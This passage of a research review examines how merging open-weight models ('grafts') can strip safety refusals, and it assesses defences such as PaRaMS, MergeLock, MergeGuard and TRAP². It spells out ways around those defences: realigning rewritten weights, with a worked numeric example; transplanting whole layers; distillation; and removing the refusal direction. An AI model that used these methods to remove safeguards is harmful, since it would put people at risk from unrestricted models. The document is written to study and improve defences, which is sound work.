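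Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, object that ART and similar methods harden refusal against one estimate of the refusal direction but leave the underlying signal in place. An attacker who estimates the direction differently may still find a usable one. INSEP tries to weaken the signal itself. For each request, let p be the position of the model's internal state along the refusal direction. INSEP measures how well p separates harmful from harmless requests with

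D = (mean p for harmful − mean p for harmless)² / (variance for harmful + variance for harmless)

If the two means are 4 apart and each variance is 1, then D is 8. If the means are only 1 apart, D falls to 0.5 and the two groups overlap heavily. INSEP trains the model to reduce D, concentrating on the requests that are easiest to separate at that point in training. Other terms in the training objective preserve the original model's refusals and its answers to harmless requests. To satisfy all of these terms, the model must base its refusals on something that remains after an attacker removes the direction.

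The team compared INSEP with six other defences, including ART, on eight chat models with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters. Four of the five attacks they used edit the weights to remove refusals, and the fifth supplies the beginning of a compliant answer. INSEP had the best average score on all eight models. The score also included coherence, directness, general knowledge and refusals of harmless requests, so a defence could not score well just by making the model useless.

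Brugere and colleagues tested five attacks, none of which is a graft. They did not test harmful fine-tuning, which they treat as a separate threat. INSEP's objective gives no clear reason to expect protection against grafts, because it constrains the internal states of the released model, and a blend or transplant has different weights and therefore different internal states. An undefended relative may contribute weights that were never trained for refusal, regardless of how the recipient's refusals work.

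INSEP might keep a protected model easy to merge, because it freezes the original weights and trains a small, low-rank addition to some of the matrices. The protected model therefore probably stays close to its relatives, unless the addition is unusually large.

ART shows that developers can extend TAR's approach beyond fine-tuning, and they could add grafts to the simulated attacks in the same way. Simulating a blend would take less compute than simulating fine-tuning, because it requires one calculation instead of dozens of training steps. But developers can simulate grafts only from donors that they have or can create, and somebody else may publish a more suitable donor after they release the model.

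## Can released weights be made hard to merge?

A developer who cannot foresee every donor could try to release weights that merge badly with all of them. Since 2025, several research teams have worked on such "unmergeable" models, which must work normally on their own but fail after a merge. The teams mainly want to protect ownership, usually against a free-rider who downloads a specialist model and merges it with another to get the specialist's skill without paying for the training or respecting the licence.

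Making released weights hard to merge is fairly well suited to defending against grafts. If every merge destroyed the recipient model's abilities, a graft would be useless even if it also removed the refusals.

### Rewriting the weights without changing the model

Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Disrupting Model Merging*, proposed a defence called PaRaMS, which relies on the permutation symmetry described in the second section. PaRaMS reorders the hidden units in each MLP so that the weights are as far as possible from those of the public base model. The protected model gives the same answers as before, but its units no longer line up with those of its relatives.

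Attention weights allow another kind of rewrite. An attention head compares words by multiplying two matrices, the queries Q and the keys K. For any invertible matrix A,

(QA)(A⁻¹Kᵀ) = QKᵀ

so a developer can change both matrices without changing their product. PaRaMS uses a diagonal A, which multiplies each column of Q by a random number and divides the matching column of K by the same number. It treats the other two attention matrices, the values and the output projection, in the same way.

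The team fine-tuned the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP on seven image tasks and merged the resulting models in pairs by adding their task vectors. An ordinary merge of the car model and the satellite-image model scored 70.3% on cars and 94.2% on satellite images. With PaRaMS applied to the car model, the merge scored 0.5% on cars and 2.1% on satellite images, so it lost the satellite-image model's ability too. PaRaMS also worked at scaling factors from 0.3 to 0.8, in merges of up to seven models, and with eight merging methods.

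PaRaMS was less effective on some language models. A version of Llama 2 that labels emotions in text scored 97.6% after an ordinary merge and 21.4% when PaRaMS protected it. On a version fine-tuned with LoRA, the team could apply only the scaling part of the defence, and the merged model still scored 52.7%.

*Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MergeLock, which changes only the attention layers but can choose A from a much wider range. It builds each A by multiplying together a random matrix, a permutation matrix and a diagonal scaling matrix. MLPs don't allow such a wide range because the activation function between their two matrices acts on each unit separately, so mixing the units beforehand would change the result. In one model's query and key matrices, the weights' average distance from the base model was 0.3 after ordinary fine-tuning, 20.1 after PaRaMS was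 applied and 270.3 after MergeLock was applied.

In tests on image models, MergeLock ruined merges under all three merging rules. It had the same effect on Flan-T5, a Google language model. Ordinary merges of two specialised Flan-T5 models averaged between 79% and 88% on language tests, while merges that included a model protected by MergeLock scored almost zero.

### An attacker who knows the defence

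Wei and colleagues also tested a free-rider who knows how PaRaMS works and has the base model. This attacker reorders the units to match the base model's weights as closely as possible, and estimates the scaling factors by a similar comparison. The team merged a house-number model with models for six other tasks. The merged model scored 84.1% when the house-number model was unprotected, 7.1% when it was protected, and 80.3% after the attacker undid the protection.

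The attack works because fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, so the base model's weights are close to the fine-tuned model's weights before the rewrite. Suppose a query weight and its matching key weight are 2 and 3 in the fine-tuned model, and 2.1 and 2.9 in the base model. The developer multiplies the first by 10 and divides the second by 10, giving 20 and 0.3. Their product is still 6, but averaging them with the base model's values gives 11.05 and 1.6, whose product is about 17.7.

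Anyone with the base model can see that the first weight, 20, is about 9.5 times the base model's 2.1. Dividing the first weight by that ratio and multiplying the second by it gives 2.1 and 2.86. Their product is still 6, and they now merge well with the base model. The true factor was 10, not 9.5, but the error doesn't matter because, as in the original rewrite, dividing one weight and multiplying the other by the same number leaves their product unchanged.

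A rewrite of the weights that exactly preserves a model's function removes no information from the model, so the protection depends entirely on how hard it is to work out the rewrite or find another that works as well. A public base model makes this much easier. Without one, an attacker could still try to align the protected model with another relative, using the re-basin methods described in the second section.

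Wei and colleagues responded by setting a random tenth of the protected model's weights to zero. This lowered the house-number specialist's accuracy by about one point and limited the attacker's recovery to 64.4%. Deleting weights helps where a pure rewrite does not, because deletion loses information.

Wang, Yang and colleagues tested realignment against both defences. The table shows the accuracy of merged ViT-B/32 models, averaged over all pairings of eight specialist image models.

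| Defence on one of the two models | Merged directly | Merged after realignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | – |
| PaRaMS | 10.2 | 84.9 |
| MergeLock | 5.7 | 10.9 |

Realignment almost completely undid PaRaMS and barely affected MergeLock, but the comparison is uneven. The method used against PaRaMS can exactly reverse its reordering of the MLP units, while the one used against MergeLock was limited to rotations, which cannot undo stretching or general mixing. Even so, rotation raised accuracy from 12.9% to 60.8% when a house-number model protected by MergeLock was merged with a handwritten-digit model.

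An attacker isn't limited to rotations. The reasoning in the two-weight example extends in principle to whole matrices, because the base model still shows roughly what each matrix looked like before the rewrite. MergeLock is probably harder to reverse than PaRaMS, but the published test doesn't show that it would withstand an attack tailored to it.

*On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) considers an attacker who has the public base model and the protected model but does not know whether the developer used a defence, or which one. The attack succeeds if it recovers a model that merges as well as the unprotected one. These assumptions are realistic for someone grafting onto a released chat model, since developers often publish the base model too.

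### MergeGuard

A defence that slightly changes the model's function may have no exact inverse. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with MergeGuard, a two-stage defence.

The first stage fine-tunes the model with a penalty on the squares of its weights. This discourages large weights and is meant to spread what the task needs over many small ones. The second stage computes

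θ_release = θ′ − βM ⊙ τ′

where θ′ is the model after the first stage, τ′ is its task vector, and M is a list of ones and zeros that selects which weights to change (⊙ means multiplying position by position). To choose M, the team masks each layer in turn and exempts the tenth of layers that the model can least do without. In the other layers, M selects the most significant tenth of the weights. The team set β to 1 in every experiment, so the formula simply returns each selected weight to its value in the base model.

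According to the paper's abstract, MergeGuard reduces merged accuracy by up to 90% while lowering the protected model's performance by less than 1.5%. The paper's results for ViT-L-14, a larger version of CLIP, do not fully support the 1.5% figure. Before any merge, MergeGuard lowered accuracy by an average of about 1.8 points over eight tasks, and by more than 4 points on cars and on one set of satellite images.

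The defence had a large but uneven effect on merged models. When the team added task vectors, average accuracy fell from 84.5% to 40.3%, below the base model's 65.1%. With AdaMerging, which learns how much weight to give each model, accuracy on traffic signs fell from 97.5% to 2.2%. With plain averaging, however, accuracy on cars fell only from 81.6% to 76.6%. On Gemma 2, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters, accuracy after merging fell from 69.6% to 1.5% in school mathematics and from 64.0% to 21.3% in programming.

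The team also compared MergeGuard with PaRaMS. In their tests, merges that included a PaRaMS model averaged 63.4%, although Wei and colleagues had reported only 6% to 7% for the same architecture. Because the two teams' results differ so much, no single figure for these defences reliably indicates how they would perform elsewhere.

It is also unclear why MergeGuard works. Chen, Tsai and colleagues argue that it increases the angle between the protected model's task vector and the free-rider's, and that an angle above about 30 degrees ruins a merge. But Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different image tasks are usually almost 90 degrees apart, and ordinary merges of those models work well.

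Two attacks designed to defeat MergeGuard recovered little. One subtracts a scaled copy of the protected model from the merged one. It raised average accuracy from 40.3% to 64.6%, which is only about the level of the base model. The other retrains while avoiding the direction in which the defence is thought to have moved the weights, and it reached 51.8%. MergeGuard's designers devised both, so the attacks' failure is weak evidence that a determined outsider would fail too.

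### Training a model to fail when rescaled

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, build the protection into fine-tuning itself. Their method, TRAP², exploits the fact that merging usually shrinks each model's task vector. A plain average of eight models, for example, keeps only an eighth of each vector. TRAP² trains a task vector τ that works at full strength and fails at other strengths, by minimising

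L(θ₀ + τ) − c · E[w(s) · L(θ₀ + sτ)]

Here θ₀ is the base model, L is the error on the task, and s is a random scale that is never very close to 1. E is the average over these scales, w(s) = 1/s gives more weight to smaller scales, and c balances the two aims.

Blending a fine-tuned model with its base model using interpolation weight λ also scales the task vector, by s = λ. TRAP² therefore trains directly against one of the main grafts considered here, the blend of a safeguarded model with its undefended base model.

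The table shows average percentage accuracy on eight image tasks. The merges add task vectors, scaled by the factor that worked best on held-out data. In the LoRA tests, each merge combined one protected model with seven ordinary ones. ConvNeXt is an image network without attention layers, so the attention rewrites of PaRaMS and MergeLock would not apply to it.

| Model and training | Base model | Ordinary, alone | TRAP², alone | Ordinary, merged | TRAP², merged |
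|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, LoRA | 42.5 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 48.3 | 23.1 |
| ViT-L/14, LoRA | 60.6 | 92.4 | 93.7 | 62.9 | 33.6 |
| ConvNeXt, LoRA | 54.6 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 49.2 | 14.7 |
| ViT-B/32, all weights | 42.5 | 87.6 | 87.4 | 50.0 | 28.5 |

TRAP² barely affected the models' performance when they ran alone, and it pushed merged models well below the base model. However, ordinary merges were already poor, and the size of the effect depended on the merging rule. Under CART, which measures each model's changes from the average of all the models, the first row's merged scores were 49.6% and 41.3%. The team also tested Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of math problems. The protected versions did about as well as ordinary ones when used alone, but their accuracy collapsed over a broad range of blends.

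Realignment should not help against TRAP², because there is no hidden rewrite to reverse. Jang and colleagues instead tested attackers who have data for the task. Fine-tuning a merged ViT-B/32 model brought it to 45.5% with TRAP² and 56.9% without it. A method that learns a separate merging coefficient for every weight reached 49.2% with TRAP² and 73.8% without it. In both attacks, the attacker had already merged the models or was merging them, so these results don't show whether some fine-tuning of the protected model before merging would remove its sensitivity to scale.

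### Would the protection carry over to safeguards?

Jang and colleagues mention bypassed safety training as one reason to prevent merging. However, their experiments, like those on the other three defences, measure task performance rather than refusals or hazardous knowledge. Lost performance is still relevant, but a graft might remove the safeguard before the defence destroys the skill.

That could happen in blends that keep most of the recipient. Jang and colleagues prove a lower limit on the damage from rescaling:

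L(θ₀ + sτ) − L(θ₀ + τ) ≥ (μ/2)(1 − s)² − ε(1 − s)

where μ is the least curvature of the loss between s and 1, and ε limits its slope at s = 1. If the slope is zero and μ is the same in both cases, the guaranteed damage at s = 0.5 is 25 times as large as at s = 0.9. The actual damage may be greater, but the guarantee is weakest near the safeguarded model. In the Gemma experiment, that was where the toxicity score fell most, though there are doubts about what that test measured. A defence for safeguards would need to make skill fail before refusal does, and developers could train for this directly by including refusals in the objective.

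Other grafts don't rescale the recipient's task vector evenly. Subtracting a safety vector from another pair of models leaves the recipient's task vector at full strength and adds another change to the weights. A layer transplant leaves the task vector at full strength in some layers and replaces other layers entirely. TRAP²'s objective does not include these grafts, but TRAP² may still disrupt them because it makes the model sensitive to its exact weights.

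PaRaMS and MergeLock can obstruct blends and vector arithmetic, but they don't protect against transplants of complete parts or layers. Each change they make to the weights cancels out within a single MLP or attention part, so every complete part still gives the same output for the same input. It follows algebraically that replacing a whole MLP with an undefended relative's would produce a hybrid that behaves exactly as it would without the defence, with no realignment needed.

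None of these defences stops a protected model from being merged with its own descendants either. As the third section showed, blending a model with a version fine-tuned from it keeps the original weights intact and scales only the changes made by fine-tuning. The units also stay in the same order. A descendant that has lost its safeguards could therefore still be a good donor, although it already has much of the recipient's skill, so a graft might be unnecessary.

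Finally, an attacker can use knowledge distillation, training a fresh copy of the base model to imitate the protected model's answers. The copy has ordinary weights and merges normally. In the house-number test, this raised merged accuracy to 82.3%, even against PaRaMS with deleted weights. Wei and colleagues expect distillation to defeat any defence that leaves the standalone model working, but consider it impractical because it takes more resources than fine-tuning a new model.

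An attacker who is willing to train could fine-tune away a safeguarded model's refusals without merging. Making a model hard to merge is therefore most useful in combination with a defence against harmful fine-tuning, such as TAR or SEAM, but it is not known whether the two kinds of training are compatible.

### Moving an unlearned model away from its original

Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025), in *WARP*, apply a related idea to unlearning, but for privacy. Someone who has a model from both before and after unlearning can compare the weights. The difference partly reflects the forgotten examples, and may reveal which examples they were or even allow the attacker to reconstruct them. WARP makes this harder by "teleporting" the weights, i.e. moving them to a different point where the model makes nearly the same predictions. It looks for a move g that minimises

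Σ ‖∇ℓ(x; gθ)‖² − β‖gθ − θ‖²

while keeping the error on retained data almost unchanged. The sum covers the forgotten examples x, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the error on each. The first term weakens the traces that these examples leave in the gradients, and the second rewards moving the weights further.

The attacker in this study has both models and fully knows how the unlearning method works. Across six unlearning methods for image classifiers, WARP reduced the attacker's advantage in identifying forgotten examples by up to 64% when the attacker saw only the model's outputs and by up to 92% when the attacker had the weights.

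These figures concern privacy attacks, so they don't show whether blending with the original model would restore that model's knowledge. Greater distance might help, as it did in Siddiqui and colleagues' classifiers. But if the move is an exact rewrite, an attacker with the original model could try to realign the weights, as with PaRaMS.

WARP's main version may avoid this problem. It restricts each layer's changes to directions that the retained data barely use. The model then behaves nearly the same on that data but can behave differently on other inputs, so there may be no exact rewrite to reverse. Maheri and colleagues' method is therefore a promising starting point for protecting unlearned models against grafts, but it would need testing with actual merges.

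### The cost to people who merge models

Wei and colleagues count nearly 30,000 merged models on Hugging Face. If developers made their releases unmergeable, people could no longer easily combine them with existing specialist models or carry fine-tuning over from an older version, as Lin and colleagues did with Llama.

Making weights hard to merge would also interfere with some safety repairs. SafeLoRA and SafeMERGE rely on the difference between a chat model and its base model. After a rewrite such as PaRaMS or MergeLock, that difference would mostly reflect the rewrite. Repairs that only average descendants of the protected release should still work, for the same reason that an attacker could still use those descendants as donors.

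Users may also not know that a model is protected. If they merge it, they can ruin the skills of every model involved without knowing why. Jang and colleagues recommend that developers label protected models as intended for standalone use.

With MergeLock, the developer can let authorised users merge the model by giving them the matrices that restore the original weights. This suits a model licensed to a few partners better than one that anyone can download, because a single leak of the matrices would let everyone restore a mergeable copy. TRAP² has no equivalent of these matrices, so a developer who wanted to let trusted partners merge the model would have to train a separate version for them. TRAP² also makes each training step take about 1.7 times as long, though the protected models often needed fewer steps to reach a given accuracy, and the developer has to tune the balance c for each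 dataset.

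## How much risk does an undefended relative add to a release?

A developer who publishes a base model alongside its chat version can argue that blending the two adds no new danger, because anyone can already download the base model, which has no safeguards. This is the "Safety Floor" argument of *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, introduced in the first section.

A blend can be more dangerous than either parent, even when every property of the blend lies exactly halfway between theirs. The argument assumes that this cannot happen. Its conclusion would follow if that were true, because the more dangerous parent is already public.

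### Why a blend can be more dangerous than both parents

A model is useful to a criminal only if it is both willing and able to help. Suppose that willingness and ability each run from 0 to 1, and that danger is their product. A base model that always complies but can do little scores 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. A capable chat model that almost always refuses scores 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. A blend halfway between them in both respects scores

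0.525 × 0.55 ≈ 0.29

which is higher than either parent. These numbers are invented and real danger is not a simple product, but any measure that requires both qualities can behave this way.

The Gemma blends in the third section suggest how this might happen in practice. The equal blend had almost the same toxicity score as the base model, but it followed instructions far better and solved 43.0% of hard competition problems, compared with 16.3% for the base model. This gain in general skill is more worrying than the blend's slightly higher score on hazardous knowledge.

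These scores don't prove that the blend is more dangerous than the base model, because neither safety test included dangerous requests. An experienced user can also get more out of a base model than standard tests suggest, for example by putting worked examples in the prompt. But without tests on dangerous requests, the floor argument is unproven too. The study's results also suggest that larger models blend better. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, the best blend barely improved on the chat model at the smallest Gemma size, but beat it by more than 4 points at the two largest sizes. If harmful skills follow the same pattern, the floor argument is weakest for the most capable models.

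The floor argument also depends on the base model already being public. That is a reasonable premise for someone merging two models that others have released, but a developer who has released neither can still decide whether to publish the base model.

### What a graft has to beat

Even a blend that is more dangerous than the base model adds nothing if the attacker has another way to get an equally dangerous model. If D is the harm that someone could do with a model, the danger that a graft adds is

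max[0, D(graft) − D(best alternative)]

The best alternative is the most dangerous of the attacker's other options. These include the undefended relative, the recipient after fine-tuning or after an edit that removes refusals without using a donor, and any unrelated public model.

Suppose the relative scores 40 on a scale of danger from 0 to 100, the fine-tuned recipient 70 and the graft 60. The graft adds no risk, because fine-tuning already produces a more dangerous model. If a new defence then lowers the fine-tuned recipient's score to 45, the same graft adds 15 points. The defence has still helped, because the most dangerous available model now scores 60 instead of 70. But a developer who tested only fine-tuning would think the danger had fallen by 25 points, when it had fallen by 10.

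The table applies this comparison to four kinds of release. Its entries are inferences from the experiments in earlier sections, because none of those studies compared a graft with these alternatives.

| Situation | What a graft adds over using the relative directly | What a graft adds over fine-tuning the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| An equally capable undefended relative is public | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, because the attacker needs neither |
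| The safeguarded model is newer or more capable than any relative | The recipient's extra skill, if it survives the graft | Little at present, but more if the safeguard resists fine-tuning |
| The developer filtered the training data, and there is no undefended twin | No hazardous knowledge, because there is no donor for it | No hazardous knowledge until somebody trains a donor, then a way to reuse that training |
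| Third parties publish undefended fine-tunes after release | Little for this release, but possibly a way to strip the next one | Little for this release, but possibly a saving on the next one |

The floor argument works well in the first situation and least well in the second. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports tests of dangerous capabilities in Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models before and after the researchers removed the safeguards. The difference grew with model size, so refusals hold back more dangerous capability in larger models. However, a small undefended model cannot donate weights to a larger one because their architectures differ, so the most likely donors are the recipient's own base model and older releases with the same architecture.

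The same tests show why grafts currently add little risk even here. Fine-tuning away the safeguards sometimes made the model's answers worse, but removing the refusal direction did not. That edit needs no donor, so an attacker would have little reason to prefer a graft unless the developer had defended the model against both fine-tuning and this kind of edit.

In the third situation, a graft might still remove refusals, since the filtered base model probably lacks refusal training. The graft could not supply the missing knowledge, and an unfiltered model from another developer would be a poor donor of that knowledge.

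The fourth situation can turn into the second. A stripped version of this year's model is at least as useful to an attacker as any graft made from it. But the developer may release an update that is more capable and harder to fine-tune. The stripped version could then serve as a donor, because the difference between its weights and the original's may work on the update, much as language training carried over from Llama 3.0 to 3.1. A developer who strengthens the safeguards in each new version therefore also has to consider everything others have made from earlier ones.

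### How many undefended relatives are there?

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. It found 12,360 relevant repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 held original stripped models, 8,164 held repackaged copies, 547 held merges and 178 held datasets.

Merges make up only 4.4% of the total, but most of the rest are copies. There is about one merge for every six original stripped models. The researchers say this kind of merging can give uncensored models abilities such as reasoning, which is close to the purpose of a graft. The count shows that people combine undefended models with others, but not how many of the merges included a safeguarded model, whether the results still refused requests, or whether they were more capable than their undefended parents.

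The totals are also approximate. An AI model sorted the search results, and the researchers did not check its accuracy against human judgements. They searched mainly by keyword, so they could easily have missed a stripped model or merge whose maker did not advertise it.

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) mapped how 17,104 language models on Hugging Face were related to one another and to training datasets, then used the map to predict which models lacked safeguards. They labelled 11,598 of them, about two thirds, as uncensored, and confirmed the label in all 84 that they sampled for testing. The label covers models that never had safeguards as well as those whose safeguards were removed. The most popular of the models that never had them, with over 19 million downloads, is an ordinary base model. This broad definition is useful for studying grafts because a base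 model can also be a donor.

Merges seem to be a small share of all uploaded models but a much larger share of the language models that people compare and use. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found merges considerably rarer than other kinds of derivative, such as fine-tuned and compressed versions. The nearly 30,000 merged models that Wei and colleagues counted would be less than 2% of that collection. But according to *Model Merging* (2026), merges make up roughly 30% of the models on a prominent leaderboard for open language models, and *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that merged language models are often more popular than their parents.

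### Can anyone trace or withdraw a donor?

Grafts are harder to trace because people often don't record where their models came from. According to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face have a parent listed. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had an important piece of metadata missing or wrong. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's. They could count only recorded relationships, so their data may understate the number of merges.

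Researchers can look for evidence in the weights instead. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks that developers build into a model, and tests that infer a model's ancestry from its weights. Neither is fully reliable. Making a watermark hard to notice conflicts with making it hard to remove. Blending models might also weaken a watermark stored as small changes to the weights, because blending shrinks those changes.

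*Witness Overlap* (2026) reports an ancestry test on merges of two models from the same family, using other models, called witnesses, as reference points. Given a merge and the shared ancestor, the test correctly identified which was which about 96% to 97% of the time with one witness, and at least 97.5% of the time with all available witnesses. It did not identify the models that had gone into the merge, so such a test could show that a suspicious model descends from a particular release, but not which donor removed its safeguards.

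Developers could not withdraw a donor even if they found one. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because it cannot recall copies that people already have.

Copies made by other people make this even harder. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 repackaged copies for each original stripped model. Lin, Li and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified had spread to five other platforms. Three accounts had made just over half of the repackaged copies, so 10a Labs argues that acting against a few large redistributors would reduce availability more than acting against the original makers.

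That might do less to stop grafts. Most repackaged copies store the weights at lower precision so that the model can run on an ordinary computer. They work well enough for direct use, but rounding could blur the small differences that a graft relies on, so the full-precision originals are probably better donors. The originals come from at least 1,055 accounts.

### The case for openness

The number of stripped models also supports a case for open release. Thousands are already available, so grafts probably add little harm at present, and the possibility of grafting alone is a weak reason to keep a model closed.

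Openness also has benefits. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that keeping some models closed could significantly hinder open science or concentrate much power. *Model Merging* notes that people with few resources can combine existing models on consumer hardware, without the custom code and careful tuning that fine-tuning requires. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, connects AI safety in the Global South with inclusion in a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, and calls for responsible openness and fair access to computing power and data.

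Undefended relatives are particularly valuable for safety research. Researchers need a base model to measure what safety training changes and to use repair methods such as SafeLoRA and SafeMERGE. Much of the evidence about grafts exists only because someone released both a safeguarded model and its undefended relative.

Some future releases may still be unsafe. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, while the Singapore Consensus puts the gap at only several months. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If open-weight models become as capable, any of those safeguards that run outside the model will be of little use.

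The safeguards that remain are less independent than they look. Bengio and colleagues define defence in depth as several independent layers of protection, arranged so that others remain if one fails. Refusal training and unlearning are not fully independent layers, because both change the same weights. If a developer applied both after pretraining, blending the model with its base model would shrink both changes at once.

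### Withholding the base model

A developer can remove the most obvious donor by publishing only the safeguarded model. Attackers then can't blend it with its base model or calculate the full difference between the two. Withholding the base model also makes anti-merging defences such as PaRaMS harder to undo.

Withholding the base model works only if the developer decides to do it before release, and it probably gains only limited time. The protection depends on nobody else publishing a good donor, and people can make one by fine-tuning the safeguards out of the released model. Given how many stripped models 10a Labs found, a popular release is unlikely to remain without one for long. Whether or not the protection lasts, researchers would lose the base model, as would people who want to adapt it to another language or repair a damaged chat version.

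Withholding the base model makes most sense when the safeguarded model resists fine-tuning well. Others would then find it hard to make an undefended descendant, and the base model might be the only good donor. With today's weaker safeguards, withholding it adds much less protection.

### Safeguarding every sibling

A developer could also publish the whole family once every member has the same safeguards, including the base model and any versions for mathematics or programming. This preserves more of the benefits of openness and prevents the developer from accidentally supplying a donor.

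The difficulty is that one failure can be enough. If a family has 20 members and each has a 95% chance of remaining defended, independently of the others, the chance that all of them remain defended is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

In practice, failures would not be independent, since a method that strips the safeguards from one sibling would probably work on the others. This raises both the chance that all the siblings' safeguards hold and the chance that they all fail. Outsiders can also weaken the safeguards by accident.

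For refusal training, then, safeguarding every sibling mostly makes the first donor harder to obtain. It is still worth doing for specialist versions, where the developer can add the safeguards before release. The choice is harder for a base model, which many people want precisely because it lacks assistant training.

### Filtering before pretraining

Filtering the training data keeps the targeted knowledge out of the base model, so publishing that model does not provide a donor that could restore it. Filtering is also more independent of refusal training than unlearning is, because blending in the filtered base model can weaken refusals without restoring the missing facts.

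Casper and colleagues note that the filtering by O'Brien and colleagues took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, although it also discarded many harmless documents. The effects of filtering seem most durable when developers remove text about an entire field of science or engineering, and much less durable for narrower scientific topics. Another team applied one version of filtering to gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Computer security is especially difficult because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

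Filtering also can't help with models that are already public. But it is the best of the three options for protecting against grafts that restore hazardous knowledge, because the developer doesn't have to control every relative. None of the three gives refusals comparable protection.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can also delay the point at which a release becomes irreversible. Casper and colleagues describe beta tests and restricted access, which let a small group use the model before everyone can download it. They also discuss keeping part of the model on the developer's servers, tying the model to secure hardware, or encrypting it. Keeping part of the model on servers slows it down and may let attackers reconstruct the hidden part. Secure hardware would suit only a few uses, and current encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than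 a modern chat model has.

A staged release would give developers time to test grafts. They could blend the new model with its base model and with known versions of earlier releases whose safeguards have been removed, then measure each blend's refusals and skill. A blend takes little work to make, but testing it thoroughly takes much more. If a blend kept the new model's skill but lost its refusals, developers could still strengthen the safeguards or decide not to release the weights.

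Few developers publish results even from adversarial fine-tuning, a more familiar test than grafting. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such results before release. The Singapore Consensus calls for worst-case assessments that include malicious fine-tuning, and these could also include tests of grafts from existing relatives. Graft tests would not cover donors that other people publish later, so the developer would need to repeat them before releasing each new version.
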